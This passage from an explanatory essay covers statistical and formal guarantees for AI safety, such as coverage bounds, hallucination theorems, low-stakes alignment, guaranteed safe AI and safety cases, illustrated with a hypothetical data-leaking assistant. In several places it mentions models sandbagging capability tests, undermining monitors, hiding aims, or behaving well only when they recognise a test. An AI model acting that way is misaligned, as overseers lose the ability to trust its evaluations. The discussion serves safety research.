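The measure suits best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model gives a good response at least 1/N of its true probability, a few times N draws will probably include one like it. For rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_M is at most one half, sampling with 2M × log(1/ε) draws earns a reward within Cov_M + ε of that earned by the responses being imitated. Conversely, for any model there is some reward on which N draws fall short by at least half of Cov_2N.

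A small KL divergence guarantees good coverage, but only weakly:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

If the excess is 5 nats per reply, N would have to be about 10^22 to bring Cov_N down to 10%. The excess can also grow with the length of the reply. Chen and colleagues construct a class of models with one adjustable number for which, with probability at least 25%, the KL divergence after training on n examples is at least H/(4n), where H is the reply length in tokens. For replies of 500 tokens and 3,000 examples, this lower bound is about 0.04 nats. A divergence of that size would allow the model to give an event absent from the data a probability of up to 4%.

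The paper's main theorem shows that coverage can be much better than the excess log loss suggests. If the model class contains the true distribution, maximum likelihood gives a coverage bound that shrinks as the number of examples grows and does not depend directly on sequence length. For example, a training set of 3,000 conversations will probably miss a kind of reply that occurs once in 10,000. If the model then gives such replies zero probability, its KL divergence is infinite, but this leaves only 0.01% of real replies uncovered.

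Chen and colleagues tested the idea on small GPT-2-style models that had to find paths through graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data used one of them. That path followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the models couldn't learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage got worse in the second half as the models increasingly favoured the common rule. Coverage predicted the success of best-of-N better than the KL divergence did when N was large, and about as well when N was small.

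A simplified version, in which a model can only guess which rule applies, shows why. A model that guesses the common rule 90% of the time has a lower log loss than one that tosses a coin, and on a single attempt it is right 82% of the time instead of 50%. With ten attempts, however, it succeeds on 96.5% of graphs, while the coin-tosser succeeds on 99.9%.

In a second experiment, with graphs of 8, 16 and 24 layers, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the path, but coverage did not change. Both experiments used artificial tasks in which the researchers knew the true distribution. For ordinary text, neither coverage nor KL divergence can be measured directly. A developer can still compare a few saved checkpoints by counting how often one checkpoint assigns a real response at least N times the probability that another does.

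Good coverage shows that a model can produce useful responses, but it doesn't limit harmful ones. Imagine an assistant that leaks in half of its replies and otherwise writes like careful staff. It gives every real staff reply half its true probability, so Cov_N is zero for every N above 2. Best-of-N sampling with a reliable leak detector would work well, but without the detector half of the assistant's replies would leak. Good coverage can also help an attacker. If the data contain a harmful response once in a million and the model gives it at least a tenth of that probability, 10 million attempts have at least a 63% chance of producing it.

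### Why calibrated models write false statements

Other results show that predicting text well can make some errors unavoidable. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, that a model can't work out from the rest of its training text. They assume that this text contains only true statements.

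If 20% of the facts mentioned in the training text appear there exactly once, then about 20% of the facts mentioned in new text will be ones the training text never mentioned, by a rule of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if its probabilities match the frequencies in real text when averaged over statements it rates as equally likely. Such a model has to give unseen statements a total probability of about 20%. But the training text doesn't show which of these statements are true, and a person has one real birthday and about 364 false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

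The theorem says that a model's rate of false statements is at least the share of facts seen only once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and some corrections. The corrections are small if the training sample is large and plausible falsehoods far outnumber unseen truths. The theorem doesn't apply to facts that appear many times or to errors of reasoning.

This is consistent with the KL inequality. Since the true text contains no falsehoods, a model that writes them 20% of the time must have an excess log loss of at least 0.22 nats per statement. It can't remove this excess without learning facts that the training text doesn't contain.

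*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) extends the argument to other kinds of error. It turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability, and tests the classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The error rate in the model's own text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, again with corrections for miscalibration and for the number of possible errors. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of statements, the model writes errors at least about 20% of the time, before these corrections.

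They also argue that training on log loss tends to make a model calibrated, because a developer could lower a miscalibrated model's loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A model can avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "I don't know", but it then stops imitating text in which people state the facts. The 2025 paper attributes the persistence of false statements partly to benchmarks, most of which reward guessing because they give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

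### Does lower loss predict better performance?

Even without a theorem, log loss might predict behaviour well in practice. Lotfi and colleagues found that an estimate of the quantity covered by their bound had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on language tasks. They made the estimate by drawing next tokens from LLaMA2-7B, because they couldn't redraw real ones, and measuring how well GPT-2 models predicted the drawn tokens.

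The correlation comes from only four models, the GPT-2 versions with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. With four points, a standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.979 runs from about 0.30 to above 0.99. The models also belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy. The accuracy tests were also close to the training objective, since the model has to predict the last word of a passage in LAMBADA and a missing word in the Children's Book Test.

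The computed bounds rank the models backwards. For the three smallest models, the bound on log loss worsened from 7.61 to 8.50 to 10.47 bits, while accuracy on LAMBADA improved from 46% to 55% to 60%. As with LLaMA2, the penalty for a longer model description outweighed the better predictions.

Other studies found that a model's loss does not determine its ability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues trained models on simplified datasets to the lowest achievable loss. Training for longer, using a larger model or changing the training algorithm then left the loss the same but changed performance on later tasks. Chen and colleagues cite several other studies in which log loss did not predict task performance, including one in which more training lowered the loss but made success over repeated attempts less likely.

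Lotfi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on sequences of integers, some generated by short formulas and some random, and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to recall the random sequences, which they could only memorise, much faster than the ability to predict the structured ones. An average loss over both kinds of sequence would not show which ability the models had lost.

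Across models of very different sizes trained in similar ways, lower loss usually goes with better performance on many tasks. But the company needs to compare leak rates of perhaps 0.1% and 0.01%, and none of these studies measured anything that rare.

### What post-training changes

A base model only predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example conversations. A log-loss bound computed for the base model doesn't cover the assistant. The chat versions of LLaMA2 had looser bounds than the base models, but we can learn little from this about whether an assistant is safer, since refusals of dangerous requests may be unlike most text on the web.

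Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model by penalising the KL divergence from the new model to the old one. They can measure this divergence because they can compute the probability of any reply under both models. If the old model produces some reply at rate r and the new one produces it at rate r′, then kl(r′‖r) is at most the divergence per reply.

This limit is weak for rare behaviour. A divergence of 1 nat per reply can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to nearly 10%, and 10 nats can raise it to about 76%. With a divergence of only 0.01 nats, post-training can eliminate a response that occurs 1% of the time. Best-of-N sampling has a tighter limit, because it can raise the probability of any response at most N-fold. With N = 1,000, a one-in-a-million response stays at or below 0.1%.

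A better base model doesn't always give a better assistant either. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data, as in the emergent misalignment experiments.

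The coverage results concern what post-training can achieve, but they assume that the distribution of prompts is the same before and after it. Chen and colleagues note that a change in prompts would add another term to the bound. Their proof that coverage is necessary applies only to best-of-N sampling, and they say that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are still unclear.

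## Which safety claims can such a guarantee support?

The company will probably want to promise more than a low average leak rate. The table lists six claims the company might make after 3,000 random conversations without a leak, and the premises each claim needs.

| Claim about the assistant | What the certificate contributes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| It leaks in at most 0.1% of conversations like those tested | The whole claim, at 95% confidence | The draws were random, the labels are right and the system hasn't changed |
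| It leaks less often than its predecessor | An upper limit for the new version | The old version's rate is higher, on the same kind of conversations and with an equally good judge |
| It will leak at most so many times next month | A limit on the expected number | Next month's conversations come from D, and failures don't arrive in large clusters |
| It will never cause one catastrophic leak | A limit on how common such leaks are, which is never zero | Something makes them impossible, such as a database that returns only one customer's records |
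| It withstands people searching for failures | Very little | Searchers can try only a limited range of inputs, or a proof covers every input |
| It has no hidden aim to leak | Very little | A theory connects aims to behaviour, or there is evidence from inside the model |

To show that the new version leaks less often than the old one, the company needs to have seen the old one leak. Suppose both versions leak equally often and each handles 3,000 conversations. Each leak is then equally likely to come from either version, so the chance that five leaks all come from the old one is about 1 in 32, or 3%. Five leaks from the old version and none from the new one are enough to support the claim at 95% confidence, but four and none are not.

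For the monthly claim, a million conversations a day is 30 million a month, so a leak rate of 0.1% gives an expected 30,000 leaks. If the leaks are independent, the total will exceed about 30,300 in fewer than 5% of months. If they can cluster, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the chance of 600,000 or more leaks in a month is at most 5%.

People who search for failures don't draw their prompts from D, and a skilled attacker can find a failure much faster than random testing would. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

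A hidden aim is even harder to test for. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic sketched in 2024, the developers can't rule out that a model could deliberately do badly on capability tests or undermine its monitors. They may have circumstantial evidence that it isn't deceiving them, but a clean test record wouldn't be enough to show that it has no hidden aim.

### When is a good average enough?

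*Low-stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a setting in which only average performance matters. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. AI systems must also be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

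His formal version concerns a sequence of T decisions. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost if the system behaves well from then on, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on the results. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved model, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

The shortfall per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so it eventually becomes small if the system runs for long enough.

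To show that a good training objective is enough to reach this goal, Christiano looks at one decision at a time. He compares the model's actual choice with a good choice, assuming good behaviour afterwards in both cases. The differences add up to the whole shortfall. Online learning theory shows that if the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights during training, keeps this kind of sum within a multiple of √T. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so for language models Christiano offers only an informal argument that something similar holds.

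Unlike a PAC guarantee, this argument doesn't need a fixed distribution D. When the inputs change, the model may do badly until retraining corrects it, but the harm in the meantime is small as long as each decision is low-stakes. However, the company has no number to check before deployment, because the argument leaves the constant unspecified.

The product ρ × k determines whether the customer-service assistant counts as low-stakes. Suppose each leak costs $10. At a leak rate of 0.1%, leaks cost $10,000 a day. If a fault makes every conversation leak and the company takes a week to fix it, the cost is $70 million. If a monitor stops the assistant within an hour, the cost is about $420,000. But if a single conversation can expose the whole customer database and cost $1 billion, faster correction doesn't help, because the damage happens before anyone can respond. The company could lower ρ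 instead, for example by giving the assistant access to only one customer's records at a time.

Christiano doesn't think a setting is safe just because the stakes are low. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody recognises as harmful. Nobody would label those changes as failures, so the loss measured for a certificate would stay low.

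OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of correction during limited use. While some staff were using a model trained for long-running tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole task histories and then restored limited access. This approach works only if the failures that reveal a problem cause tolerable harm.

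### Proofs about a model of the world

For high-stakes systems, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee that doesn't rest on tests alone. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
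- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the assistant, a specification might forbid any message that gives one customer's data to another. The world model would have to include what the database returns and whether a login proves who is typing. Without a world model, the verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs. The same message containing an order number may be harmless if it goes to the customer who placed the order and harmful if someone else is using the account.

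Dalrymple and colleagues accept that extensive testing can support a quantitative claim. In their example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention "probably" has a failure rate below one in a million miles. By the zero-failure formula, the confidence in that claim is only 63%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is three failures per million miles. Their main objection is that such a claim holds only while conditions stay the same. Deployment itself can change D, since human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. Another of their objections is that a system that behaves well only because it recognises the test is hard to rule out by testing.

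"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to check. Strong guarantees start at level 8. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound that the true probability of failure never exceeds. A bound computed from held-out data looks similar, but it can be false with probability δ. It also has no explicit world model. Its assumptions about the world are only implicit in the data, which puts it at level 0 on the paper's separate scale for world models.

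A proof's value still depends on the accuracy of its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate in a footnote that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error probability of 0.1% per step and 3,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 5%.

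### Are such models and specifications out of reach?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the code wouldn't cause a failure in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

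He also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, researchers would have to simulate a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. For a chatbot, modellers wouldn't know whose mind to simulate, because anyone might read its answer.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather have researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for current verification tools.

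Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For the virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. The proofs also don't have to cover the weights of a large model, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

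She adds that a monitor can compare the world with the model's predictions while the system runs, and switch to a simpler backup if they diverge. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the situation after the next two steps. This suits a power grid better than the customer-service assistant, because a backup can't undo the disclosure once the assistant has sent a customer's address to a stranger.

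Other replies dispute what the proposal promises. Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, because a specification can allow some probability of harm. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, says the plan was always for DNA synthesis machines to make only sequences from a list that a biosafety board had approved, not to predict which sequences are harmful.

Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't look promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. She sees better prospects in fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but current and near-future AI in general to argue that it is needed. He calls the approach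 vaporware and asks for a working demonstration.

For the customer-service assistant, a proof can cover what the account database returns, while sampling is still the more practical way to learn how often the assistant says something it shouldn't with the data it has.

### Target failure rates and evidence about process

Engineers in other industries don't rely on a measured failure rate alone. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system in continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

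The standard treats random hardware failures and systematic failures differently. Engineers can calculate the rate of random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, from data on parts. Systematic failures, such as a software bug, come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions arise. For these, the standard calls for evidence of how developers specified, built, reviewed and tested the system and how they control changes, with stricter methods at higher levels. Supporting level 4 at 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 34,000 years of operation without a failure.

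As Littlewood and Strigini argued, a good process is weak evidence that a product meets a particular failure rate. For the assistant, evidence about process is more useful for supporting the certificate's premises. Records can show that the company drew the conversations at random, that nobody changed the system prompt after the test, and that the people who labelled the conversations didn't know which version they were judging.

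Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as a framework of the same type. In their summary, however, the levels classify models by the harm they could enable or cause and don't set a target failure rate. A developer can therefore know a model's level without having a target failure rate for its certificate to meet.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A certificate can be evidence for one step of that argument, and the rest of the safety case has to defend the certificate's premises.

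*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early framework for advanced AI with four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that strong enough controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A certificate fits best in the argument from control, where it can bound how often harmful outputs get past a monitor under stated conditions. It adds less to an argument from inability, because a model that fails a task on every test might have failed on purpose or might succeed with better prompting.

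OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

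The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating, isolate models in secure test environments and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also set thresholds that would block a run and track whether models recognise tests, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later deployment inside or outside the company.

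The review process is closer to older safety practice. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company has to start a plan for pausing all affected runs. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

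These procedures address several premises in the first table, including that a model might have a clean record because it recognises tests. But 卜's account describes measures, reviews and deadlines without giving a target failure rate, sample size or confidence level. Under one of the guidelines, monitors should have high recall (the same quantity as a judge's sensitivity) on known types of misbehaviour. A certificate could quantify that recall, but only for types already identified.

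By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside customers. It also described several layers of protection, so that one failed safeguard would not necessarily lead to harm. To measure how much protection the layers provide, OpenAI would have to test them together.

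### Log loss as a threshold

Another proposal from OpenAI, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, would have AI companies show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they would base the thresholds on perplexity, which is the exponential of average log loss, combined with other evaluations.

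Perplexity is 2 raised to the log loss in bits per token, so the bound of 4.28 bits for LLaMA2-7B corresponds to a perplexity of about 19. In the proposal, a low perplexity is a sign that a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. The proposal therefore doesn't have to derive safe behaviour from log loss, which only determines when a developer has to provide other evidence.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published for its own models come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. An independent evaluator could avoid this last problem by measuring log loss on fresh text, with a held-out bound for the sampling error. The evaluator would need access to the model's token probabilities, and laboratories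 that split text into tokens differently would have to report the loss per character or byte.

### What a usable certificate states

A reader can't use "at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence" without knowing what the numbers refer to. Lamb and colleagues supply most of this information for their guardrail certificates. The table shows what a complete certificate for the customer-service assistant could look like.

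| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 12, with its system prompt, decoding settings and tools as they stood on 1 September |
| Distribution | All conversations that version 12 held with customers from 1 to 30 September, about 1% of them hostile |
| Sampling unit | One whole conversation; 3,000 drawn at random across the month |
| Loss | 1 if any message reveals another customer's details, quoted or paraphrased; 0 otherwise |
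| Label source | Two trained readers for each conversation, who together caught 95 of 100 planted leaks |
| Result and selection | No leaks found; version 12 was the only candidate, and the company tested it once |
| Accuracy (ε) | 0.14% |
| Confidence (δ) | 5%, half for the sample of conversations and half for the test of the readers |
| What voids it | Any change to the model version, a new market or product, an attack that starts to spread, or signs that the assistant treats sampled conversations differently |

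The limit is 0.14% instead of 0.1% because it allows for leaks that the readers miss. The readers caught 95 of 100 planted leaks, so the company can be 97.5% confident that they catch at least 88.7% of such leaks. The limit on reported leaks is 0.123% at the same confidence, and dividing it by 0.887 gives 0.14%. This assumes real leaks are as easy to spot as planted ones.

The entry on selection is there because choosing among several versions, or retesting after a failure, would have raised ε.

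One leak in use doesn't void the certificate, because its 0.14% limit allows about 1,400 leaks a day if the assistant handles a million conversations daily. To check whether the limit still holds, the company can have the readers examine a fresh random sample of 3,000 conversations. If the true rate is still at most 0.14%, the chance that they find nine or more leaks is below 3%, so nine would be good evidence that the limit no longer holds.
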